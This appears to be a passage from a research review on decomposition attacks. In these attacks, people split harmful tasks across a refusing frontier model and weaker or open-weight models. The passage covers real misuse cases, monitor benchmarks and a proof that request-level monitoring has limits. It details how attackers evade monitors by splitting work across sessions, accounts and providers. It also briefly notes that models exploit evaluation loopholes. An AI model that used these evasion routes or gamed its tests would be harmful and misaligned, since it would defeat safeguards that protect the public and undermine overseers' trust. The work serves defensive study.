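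Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a later case in which an Iranian group used free accounts to build phishing pages and spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group broke the work into smaller pieces. Kothamasu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in their benchmark. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, so the size of the effect in this case is unknown.

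Another group, in northern Yemen, used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It closed the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline.

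Some harmful projects consist mostly of ordinary requests. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes suspected schemes to get jobs by deception, in which people used ChatGPT to prepare supporting materials. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported a fraudulent employment scheme run from North Korea. A request for help with a job application gives no grounds for refusal, because the deception lies in who sends the application. A person running such a scheme therefore has little use for a second, compliant model. Each report shows people using a single provider's model for permitted work. The similarity between the schemes does not show that the same people used both companies' models.

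Brown and colleagues cite a January 2025 incident in Las Vegas as an example of misuse. A man blew up a truck outside a hotel, and police said he had earlier asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The fact that he asked first does not show that the answers changed what he built, or that he would have failed without them. The public account concerns one person and one model, and it is weak evidence even for uplift from that model.

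### Several models for different steps

By October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use more than one model. One influence operation, probably of Russian origin, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had each flagged the same actor, which suggests the actor used both companies' models.

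The DeepSeek case resembles a pairing of a closed model with an open-weight one, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. But people can also use DeepSeek through its online service, and the use of both products does not show that DeepSeek did anything ChatGPT had refused. Cost, language or habit could explain the use of both equally well.

According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the devices themselves. The AI services evidently helped an unsophisticated attacker do simple things on a large scale. All of them were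 commercial, so the case does not show an unguarded model running on the attacker's own hardware.

The clearest example of different models in different roles is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a Chinese studio. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to these characters. The studio also mixed in real people, for whom a small model from another company suggested replies, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. Anthropic says the studio deliberately gave each provider a separate role.

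In that case the work was divided by ability, since Claude could not make the pictures. Claude also did the deceptive part itself and stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a decomposition attack, that part would have gone to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation, but this does not show whether refusals are the reason.

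### Cases that come closest to a pairing

Three cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report have some of the features of a refusing model paired with a compliant one.

| Case | Claude refused part of the work | Another model did the refused part | The other model ran on the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Electronic-warfare software in China | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
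| Research platform for virologists | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

In Mali, a consultant used Claude as the main engineer for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models and produces intelligence dossiers on phone numbers. As in the experiments, the closed model did the skilled work and a local model did the part that directly affected the victims. But Claude's work was itself harmful, because the consultant had it build a mass-interception platform, which Anthropic's rules forbid. An attacker who can get a closed model to do this does not need to hide the purpose by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests. Closing the account stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in use, which no longer depended on Claude.

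In the Chinese case, a researcher built software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets, with a scenario that included 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic does not say what that model did, and a military researcher might want a local model simply to keep secret material off a foreign company's servers.

In the virology case, a platform gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. It sent more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude also helped edit one group's write-up of its research on altering a virus. The platform passed on whole requests, whereas in a decomposition attack, Claude would have answered the harmless parts of each one. Anthropic does not say whether the permissive models were weak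 or had public weights. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm.

In another biology case, Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk virus research on its stronger models, so a researcher spent weeks working with two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Unlike a decomposition attack, this approach did not give the researcher the stronger models' capability.

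Another OpenAI case may have combined the two kinds of model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan what they called "cyber special operations", including one against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI had described the same person four months earlier in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). It also found that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. This would be consistent with using ChatGPT to help with plans and a local model to write what ChatGPT will not, but the June report does not say which model did which part.

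The operators of the two operations that OpenAI exposed in June did not follow that strategy. They had ChatGPT write the social media comments themselves, and it refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI could not determine why the operators had chosen American models.

None of these cases clearly shows someone using a strong model's harmless answers to help an unguarded open-weight model do what the strong one refused.

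### What providers cannot see

The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that the attack is rare, because the attack is unusually hard to detect. If an attacker runs the unguarded open model on a private machine, no company logs the harmful part of the work, and the closed model's provider receives only ordinary questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups pair a closed model with a local one in a given year, and that providers have a 1% chance of recognising each group, independently of the others. The chance that no case comes to light is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If providers have a 5% chance of recognising each group, it falls to about 0.6%. Nobody has measured the real rate, so an empty record could mean that there are very few such groups, or that there are many and detection is very poor.

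Misuse also enters the record only if someone detects it. Anthropic based an analysis of hacking misuse on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators caught them. People who divide their work well enough to look harmless are less likely to be among them. Anthropic then chooses which cases to publish, and it says that those in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical of misuse. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how common each method is, and the published harms are probably worse than average.

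A provider that finds an operation still sees only part of it. Anthropic writes that its view of influence operations ends once they go live, and that it relies on outside research to learn what happened next. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a similar limit at OpenAI. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation whose staff had used ChatGPT to write their internal reports. OpenAI could read the reports but could not corroborate all their claims, and the operators had asked its models to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for.

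Other evidence can fill some of the gaps. Operators sometimes tell a closed model about tools they run elsewhere, which is how the local models in Mali and China were discovered. Companies also exchange tips, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya. Investigators who start from the victims are not limited to one provider's logs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on misuse of Google's Gemini models. But a phishing message or a stolen file seldom shows which model the attacker used.

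Google found that the underground trade in illicit AI tools matured in 2025, with sellers offering products for phishing, malware and finding security flaws. It also says that nothing directly prevents attackers from developing their own tools. Attackers can thus easily obtain a compliant model outside the main providers' control, which makes it feasible to combine one with a refusing frontier model but does not show that anyone does.

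### A laboratory trial with novices

Threat reports also cannot show how much a model helped, because nobody knows what the same person would have done without it. Researchers can measure this in a randomised trial, where they assign people at random to work with or without a model. Any difference in results beyond chance then comes from the model.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks that together model a type of work with both peaceful and harmful uses. The team registered its plan in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed the statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group. Earlier hands-on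 studies were rare, and most were short or involved ten people or fewer.

About 4 of the 77 people with model help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference of 1.4 points has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9 points worse with a model to 6 points better. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for novices attempting the whole sequence, but it leaves open the possibility that models nearly double a small chance of success.

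The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Models may have helped novices a little with single steps, but not enough for them to finish the whole sequence, which is long and hard to complete even if each step becomes somewhat easier. So few people in either group finished that the main measure could hardly detect a modest improvement.

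The result is a useful check on the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Such tests do not measure whether a novice knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer, or can physically carry out the instructions.

### What a trial of combined models would need

Hong and colleagues compared people with and without model help but did not vary which models refused, so their result cannot isolate what a refusing model adds for someone who already has a compliant one. It does offer indirect evidence. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, a strong model without refusals, asked directly, gave better answers than any attack on the version that refused. If novices gain little in the laboratory from a strong model that answers everything, they will probably gain no more from one they can consult only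 through harmless questions. This inference holds for models of the same generation and for laboratory work, but does not extend to better models or to tasks such as hacking, where software can carry out the plan.

A direct test would need at least three randomly assigned groups. The first would have the internet and an unguarded open-weight model, and the second would have the same tools plus a closed model with its safeguards on. The difference between their results would measure the misuse uplift people get from adding the closed model. A third group would have a helpful-only version of the closed model instead, and comparing it with the second would show how much help the safeguards blocked.

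The number of participants would be a serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, a trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

people in each group. Three groups would need about 1,300 people, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Testing shorter tasks that more people can finish would reduce the number, but it would also measure something further from the complete harmful act.

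Even a trial of that size would measure only how much models help novices. The virologists in Anthropic's case studies already had laboratories and training, so a model that saves weeks of analysis might help them more than one that explains the basics. The trial also would not measure the automated misuse that Jones and colleagues had in mind.

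## What the closed model's provider can detect

A closed model's provider can examine only its own side of a pairing. It can judge each request alone, or together with the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the traffic of other accounts. Researchers have tested detectors of all these kinds, and those that examine more context have generally caught more misuse. A proof published in August 2026 shows the limit of that improvement.

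### Why a single request shows so little

An accountant and someone planning a fraud might both ask how payroll software exports its records. If they use the same wording, no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 accountants and one fraudster send this question in a month. The provider must either turn away 1,000 honest customers or help the fraudster.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of an answer from who ends up with it. A harmful task needs several pieces, and honest users ask for the same pieces. An answer does harm only if one party collects all the pieces, which happens after the answers have left the provider's servers.

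Real requests are seldom perfectly disguised. GPT-5 refused about half the fragments of biology questions, which suggests that their wording still hinted at the purpose.

### Classifying requests one at a time

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a retitled version of their benchmark paper, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well a classifier finds such traces. They had a small model break up questions from their benchmark, which strong models refuse, and questions from WMDP, which strong models answer. The classifier had to tell which set each fragment came from. They ran the same test on jailbreak prompts.

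The team reports the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Classifier | Jailbreak prompts | Fragments of divided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard after training on the attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

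An AUC of 0.60 means the classifier ranks a harmless fragment above a harmful one about 40% of the time. Training helped, but the conditions favoured the defender. The team trained Llama Guard on a labelled fifth of the prompts, and the same small model had written both the training and test prompts. A provider would not normally have labelled samples from the model its attacker uses.

The test was also hard for the classifier because the harmless fragments came from WMDP's technical questions, which resemble what scientists and security professionals ask. The scores would probably be much higher against ordinary traffic, such as recipes and cover letters. But a provider that wants to keep its scientific customers needs a classifier that also does well on technical questions.

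### Judging an account's history

If a provider can link requests to one account, it can look for a pattern across them. It can have a classifier read the account's most recent requests, but a classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it misses older evidence. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious past prompts, however old, and had a classifier judge them together with each new prompt.

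This raised the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. It had done worse than Llama Guard on single prompts, so its advantage probably came from reasoning about how the prompts fitted together.

An AUC doesn't show how many honest users a provider would wrongly flag. With the detector set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, between 81% and 87% of its alarms were false. (The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but in every row they equal one minus the precision, which is the share of alarms that were false.) When prompts were judged one at a time and harmful ones were rare, nearly every alarm was false. Mixing the suspicious requests with innocent ones made all the classifiers less reliable.

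With four in five flags being false alarms, a provider could reasonably send flagged accounts to a human reviewer, but closing them automatically would punish many honest people. The detector also read only the user's prompts. Refusals might improve detection, since an account refused on half its biology questions would stand out, although honest specialists get refusals too.

### Following a conversation

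Other monitors follow one conversation as it develops. They suit agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm (2025) to test such monitors. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports that DecomposedHarm turns harmful agent tasks into sequences of innocent-looking requests, which people checked by hand. A monitor succeeds if it raises an alarm at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. Chen and colleagues found that unrelated harmless requests in the sequence made an attack harder to recognise.

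That rule gives full credit to an alarm on the first message, which may contain nothing objectionable. Pramod and colleagues therefore propose a common benchmark that also scores timing. It contains about 6,200 transcripts, some built from DecomposedHarm and others involving prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. Each harmful transcript is marked with a harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that carries out the goal. Only an alarm inside the window counts as well timed.

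The table gives results on divided tasks for four of the 17 monitor set-ups. All four use Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, and are allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flagged inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
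| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Even the best of these monitors raised its first alarm at the right time in only half the attacks, although the monitors look excellent by the usual measure. That figure is optimistic because the team chose the thresholds on the same transcripts it scored. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the timing scores fell by about 12 points on average.

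Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm. An early alarm is better than a late one for a provider trying to prevent harm, but it rests on weaker evidence, because an honest user might take the same step.

On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful point. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. A provider trying to identify dangerous customers might not, since a refused request can still be evidence of what someone wants.

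These AUCs are far above the 0.60 for fragments of biology questions, and even the monitor that reads one message at a time reaches 0.90. This is probably because the agents in these transcripts carry out the harm themselves, for example by sending a phishing email, so the transcripts contain the evidence. When a person pairs two models, the weak one carries out the harm elsewhere, and the closed model's transcript may contain no harm window. The scores therefore probably overstate how well monitors would detect attacks that use a pair. Also, one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and language models rather than people marked where the harm began in the divided tasks.

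### Watching many accounts at once

A person can spread the pieces of a task across several accounts so that no conversation or account history contains them all. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this situation. It uses stateful monitoring, which evaluates a request together with earlier ones.

A small language model first scores how suspicious each new request is. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all users. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one. When a request looks suspicious, or its cluster has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious requests together and decides whether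 to refuse. Comparing a request with cluster averages is much quicker than comparing it with every earlier request, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The test resembles misuse that pairs a closed model with an open-weight one. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave parts of hacking exercises to separate sessions of GPT-5.2, and the monitor had access only to those sessions. The team hid them among harmless coding and web conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor denied any of the attack's requests.

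| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reads each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Compares conversations across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Reads each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped at both levels of traffic and caught attacks about 30% earlier. With only 50 attack tasks, each detection rate has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. The difference between the two monitors is more reliable than these errors imply, because both were tested on the same tasks.

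The false alarms are a bigger problem in practice. One test stream contained 27,200 harmless conversations, 100 for every attack, and a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would block about 400 of them. The ratio in a real provider's traffic is probably far higher. If it were a million to one, the same rate would block 14,700 harmless conversations for every attack. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

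Six people who knew the monitor's full design then spent two months trying to defeat it, and the team used their findings to improve it. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse variations of the same prompt across accounts. An attacker who disguises the pieces thoroughly enough can still hide much of the evidence.

### What requests cannot reveal

Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. In one case, a single attacker controls all three and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to strangers. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor must treat them the same way, although only the first ends in harm.

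Sun and colleagues prove this for any monitor that sees every request and knows which ones the provider can link to each other. The result also covers anything the provider calculates from the requests, including draft answers and a better classifier's scores, because no calculation can add information about who will pool the answers if the requests contain none.

They then calculate how much protection a provider can buy by refusing some honest requests. The best possible monitor leaves the attacker with a success rate of

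attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the expected number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks during one attack campaign. Each harmful task has a piece that gets the fewest harmless requests. D is the number of those requests, summed over all the tasks.

A single task with invented numbers shows where the formula comes from. The task needs three pieces, and there are 2, 5 and 10 harmless requests for them respectively. The provider can't tell the attacker's request for a piece from the harmless ones, so it can be sure of blocking the attacker only by refusing every request for that piece. Blocking one piece is enough to stop the attack, and the piece with the fewest harmless requests has 2, so D = 2. If the provider flips a coin and blocks that piece only on heads, it refuses 1 harmless request on average and stops the attack half the time. The formula gives the same answer, 1 −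 1/2 = 50%.

With several tasks, the formula describes the one the monitor protects least well. In the balanced case that Sun and colleagues work through, there are 91 tasks with 365 pieces between them, and one harmless request for each piece. The cheapest piece of every task costs one refusal, so D = 91. A provider willing to deny 1% of the harmless requests can block 3.65 of them on average, which leaves

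1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 0.96

or a success rate of about 96%. Stopping every attack would mean denying 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or about 25%.

That quarter reflects an average of four pieces per task. If each task had ten pieces, with one harmless request for each, stopping every attack would spoil 10% of the harmless requests, because the provider would need to spoil only one piece in ten. Dividing a task more finely can make each piece look more innocent, but it also gives the provider more places to interrupt the task.

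Sun and colleagues also collected 11,393 real test requests for the same pieces, 10 to 53 for each. On this data, stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. Limiting that share to 1% would leave the attack success rate at about 94%.

### What the formula assumes

The attacker fixes the whole plan in advance and tries each piece once. The listed pieces are the only way to complete a task, and no harmless request counts towards more than one piece. The provider knows exactly what every request supplies and which piece of each task the fewest harmless users ask for. This assumption strengthens the result, because a real provider knows less and can only do worse.

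The crucial assumption is that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from the harmless ones. Sun and colleagues found that if the harmless requests come from a stable group of accounts the provider recognises, and the attacker uses new accounts, a monitor that blocks new accounts can stop every attack while denying about 0.8% of the harmless requests. If the honest users also arrive through new accounts, that share is again 17.5%. When attackers can try repeatedly and learn from refusals, no monitor that denies few honest requests can keep their success rate low.

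The denial rates are shares of the harmless requests for these particular pieces, not of all traffic. If one harmless request in 1,000 asks for such a piece, denying a quarter of those requests affects only one harmless request in 4,000 overall. A provider might accept that, but the people it turned away would mostly be programmers and security workers doing their ordinary jobs. To limit refusals to these pieces, the provider would also need a complete list of harmful tasks and their pieces.

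### Realistic monitors on matched requests

Sun and colleagues tested eight real monitors on programming tasks to see how close they come to the best possible one. Each monitor could deny at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table gives results for a single attempt, including two reference cases that use information no provider has.

| Monitor | Attack success | Harmless requests for the same pieces denied |
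|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Version of the monitor that clusters requests across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what every request supplies | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact knowledge of who collects the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows compare a provider that knows exactly what each request supplies with one that knows who collects the answers. The first must still turn away more than a fifth of the honest people who ask for the same things, while the second need not turn away any.

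Most of the classifiers recognised content well, separating requests for the listed pieces from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. Their AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54 when they had to separate the attackers' requests from harmless requests for the same pieces. Some at first seemed able to make this distinction, but they were detecting a standard opening that the researchers had accidentally left in the harmless requests.

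The clustering monitor did much better in its designers' test, where the harmless traffic consisted of general coding and web tasks. It could succeed there by detecting that several requests seemed to belong to a hacking exercise, which does not help when honest users ask for the same things. The failure in the table may also be partly due to the adaptation, which gave nearly every request the same score.

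Which test better describes a real provider depends on how many honest people ask for the pieces an attacker needs, and nobody has published that figure. Sun and colleagues constructed their harmless requests, and public records do not show who pools answers. Many honest people must ask for common programming functions. Hardly any may ask a rare question in a specialised science, so a provider could refuse it without turning away many honest users.

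### Limiting what answers give away

A provider could instead limit how much any answer helps an attacker. Glukhov and colleagues analyse this approach using their measure of leakage, which tracks how far an answer moves the attacker towards a forbidden conclusion.

In their simplest scheme, the provider returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. Let ε be the most leakage the provider will tolerate from one reply, and L the expected leakage in the worst case, over all the questions someone might ask and all the attackers it wants to guard against. Then

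t = min(ε/L, 1)

keeps the expected leakage below the ceiling. Wherever the provider applies the scheme, honest users get a fraction t of the usefulness they had before. If L is 2 and the provider tolerates 0.1, the model answers only 5% of the time.

The model has to answer less often when attackers can combine answers. If the answers are independent in a suitable sense, the limit on total leakage is the sum of the limits on single replies. Brown and colleagues allowed twelve questions in each attack on the biology questions. To keep the total below 0.1 over twelve questions, each reply could leak only about 0.008, and the model would answer about 0.4% of the time.

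A second theorem covers every scheme that stays within the ceiling. It limits how much an honest user can learn from a reply to at most the sum of ε, a measure of how far the user's question differs from the forbidden one, and a measure of how much the reply supports permitted conclusions. Under such a rule, someone asking about medieval history loses little information, while someone whose legitimate work is close to a forbidden subject may lose nearly all of it.

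The theorem gives the direction of the trade-off, but not its size for any real model. To calculate L, a provider would need to consider every possible question and everything an attacker might already believe. The scheme must also treat each reply separately, because Glukhov and colleagues assume that an attacker can open independent conversations. A provider that could reliably recognise a returning person might instead give each person a total allowance, which would restrict an honest user with one or two sensitive questions much less.

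### Verified identity

Sun and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs information from outside the requests, or a limit on what attackers can combine. Verified identity is the most direct source of outside information. It links requests that one person sends through different accounts, and it makes new accounts harder to obtain. This moves the provider towards the favourable case, in which it is familiar with most honest users and a newcomer stands out.

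Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could build on existing checks, since anyone opening many accounts needs many ways to pay, and banks already have to verify their customers. Rapid switching between accounts may also attract attention. They cite Anthropic's response to the hacking campaign by GTG-1002, which included banning the accounts involved, as evidence that action against accounts can work.

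An identity check still doesn't show who pools the answers, because several verified people can cooperate and one account can serve many people, as happened with the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. Even after linking all of someone's requests, the provider would still face false alarms, which made up most of the alarms in the test of account histories. A security tester, for example, may legitimately ask for every piece of an attack.

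Identity checks would considerably reduce privacy, because people ask language models about their health, legal troubles and politics. A provider that checks identity documents can attach a real name to these questions, and so can anyone who steals or demands the records. People without accepted documents would lose access. Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. Such a credential could prove that a user is a distinct person without revealing who they are, which would help a provider link requests but not investigate the person behind them. Providers could also limit checks to the few fields where they matter most.

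### Access limited by purpose

A provider can limit access by purpose, giving sensitive help only to people who have shown a reason to need it, such as staff of a registered laboratory. It then doesn't have to guess people's intentions from their questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggested a version of this for scientific help.

The pieces of a divided task look harmless, so to keep them from attackers, the provider would have to withhold harmless-looking answers from everyone without approval. This would burden people such as students, hobbyists, small companies and researchers without a recognised institution. The burden can be heavy, as with Anthropic's strictly filtered demonstration system, which refused almost all ordinary chemistry questions. An approved insider with harmful intentions would still get the answers.

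Sun and colleagues also mention restricted tools and sandboxes, which are closed environments where code runs without access to anything outside. A provider that runs an agent's work on its own servers can see what happens to the results and stop a harmful step. This offers little protection if customers can take the code with them, which many pay to do.

### Signals shared between providers

An attacker can also split a task across several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of it. Another company's records count as new information for the proof, because a provider could not derive them from its own traffic. Companies already exchange some tips, as the Kenyan case showed.

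Sharing information between companies helps only if they can recognise the same person in both sets of records, so it depends partly on identity checks. Even with sharing, they cannot see how an open-weight model is used on the attacker's own computer. None of these monitoring studies measured how much sharing would improve detection.

The risk to users depends on what the companies share. Full conversations would be the most informative, but sharing them would give customers' private questions to firms they never chose to deal with. A list of banned accounts reveals less but is also less useful against someone who has not yet been caught. In either case, one company's mistake can lead every other provider to block the same person. If most alarms are false, as they were in the test of account histories, companies that act on each other's alarms without checking them could shut many honest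 people out of all the leading models.

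## Whether testing each model alone gives a misleading result

If a provider often can't recognise a pairing after release, the tests that developers run beforehand are more important. Developers usually test one model at a time, which Jones and colleagues call inadequate. It is easy to show that such tests can miss what two models can do together, but much harder to say how often this matters.

### The argument in four steps

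1. A closed model passes a misuse test because it refuses the harmful tasks.
2. An open-weight model passes the same test because it attempts the tasks and fails.
3. On some harmful tasks, a person who uses both models succeeds where each model alone fails.
4. Two passes therefore do not show that it is safe for both models to be available.

The conclusion follows from the threat model, in which the attacker chooses at every round which model to ask. A test of the closed model covers only attacks that send every request to that model, and a test of the open one covers only attacks that send every request there. Neither test covers an attack that moves back and forth. Let M(S) be the misuse rate of the strong model alone, with its safeguards on. The two tests then guarantee only that

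M(W, S) ≥ max(M(W), M(S))

because an attacker who has two models can always ignore one of them. This sets a floor under the pair's misuse rate but no ceiling. In the invented example, the strong model scored 0%, the weak one 3% and the pair 54%. One consistent example of this kind is enough to show that the inference from two passes to a safe pair is invalid.

The third step of the argument needs evidence, which comes from the code experiment for one kind of task, with pairs such as Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus. The argument shows that single-model tests could give the same results whether or not a pair is dangerous, but it doesn't show that any pair beyond those tested is dangerous.

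Testing models one at a time can reveal the danger if testers measure each model on each part of the task. In the invented task, they would have found that one model does the hard part 90% of the time and the other does the easy part 60% of the time, and could have multiplied these rates to predict that the pair would succeed 54% of the time. Testers miss the danger only when they record scores just for whole tasks. But testing the parts requires knowing in advance how an attacker would divide the task, and multiplying the scores leaves out the work of joining the pieces. Testing the pair directly avoids the second problem and, if a model does the dividing, much of the first.

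### How often both models pass

The argument applies only where the open model fails alone, and recent open-weight models often don't. Brown and colleagues had to discard 96% of their refused biology questions because open-weight models did too well on them. Even allowing for lucky guesses, testing the open model alone would already have shown cause for concern on many of those questions. Similarly, in hacking tests with 2026 models, Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of 43 real-world tasks alone and three more with GPT-5.5's help. Anyone worried by the combined result would probably have been worried by what Gemma did alone.

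The remaining tasks, though few, may still be important because open models cannot do them. A developer has the most reason to put safeguards on a closed model when it can do something that no freely available model can.

Passing results from testing each model alone are also not misleading when the hard part of a task is harmful, because the strong model's refusal then protects people. The experiments do not show how common such tasks are.

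### Capability and safeguards measured separately

A developer can test a closed model with its safeguards on or test a helpful-only version. Brown and colleagues note that providers and their testers often have access to helpful-only versions, while attackers do not. The two tests measure different things, and pairing the closed model with an open one affects their results differently.

To continue the invented example, suppose that a helpful-only version of the strong model does the easy part 95% of the time.

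| What the attacker can use | Hard, harmless part | Easy, harmful part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model with safeguards | 90% | 0% (refuses) | 0% |
| Weak model | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Both of these | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Helpful-only strong model | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

The pair does worse than the helpful-only model because the weak model does the easy part less well. As long as the strong model is at least as good at every part, the helpful-only score is an upper bound on what any pairing with that weak model can achieve. A low helpful-only score therefore gives some reassurance about pairs too, which a low score with the safeguards on does not.

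The bound is only rough, and it fails if the two models are good at different things. Suppose one model does the first part of a task 90% of the time and the second part 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Each completes the whole task 9% of the time alone, and together they complete it 81% of the time, although neither refuses anything. In Jones and colleagues' image experiment, for example, Stable Diffusion could edit pictures and DALL-E 3 could not.

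A helpful-only test can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An attacker may also have more time, more attempts and better software than the testers had.

When the helpful-only score is high, the decision to release depends on the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tse and colleagues say more generally that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds because safeguards and restricted access offset some of the risk.

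How much the safeguards reduce risk depends on what other models the attacker has. In the example, when the frontier model is tested alone, they appear to cut the misuse rate from 85.5% to 0%. For an attacker who also has the weak model, they cut it only to 54%, a reduction of 31.5 points, or a little over a third of the apparent one. The safeguards are still worth having, but a developer who credits them with the full 85.5-point reduction overstates their effect.

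The biology results allow a rough estimate of how much GPT-5's safeguards still hold back when it is paired with a weak model. The team kept only questions on which several strong models without strict refusals agreed, so a GPT-5 that refused nothing would probably have answered nearly all of them. With GPT-5's help, the weak model could answer about a third without guessing, so the safeguards and the losses from dividing the questions together held back about two thirds of what GPT-5 could have contributed. This estimate comes from 50 questions and one small weak model, but it suggests that pairing can remove a substantial part of the safeguards' value, though not all of it.

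### What a test of the open model leaves out

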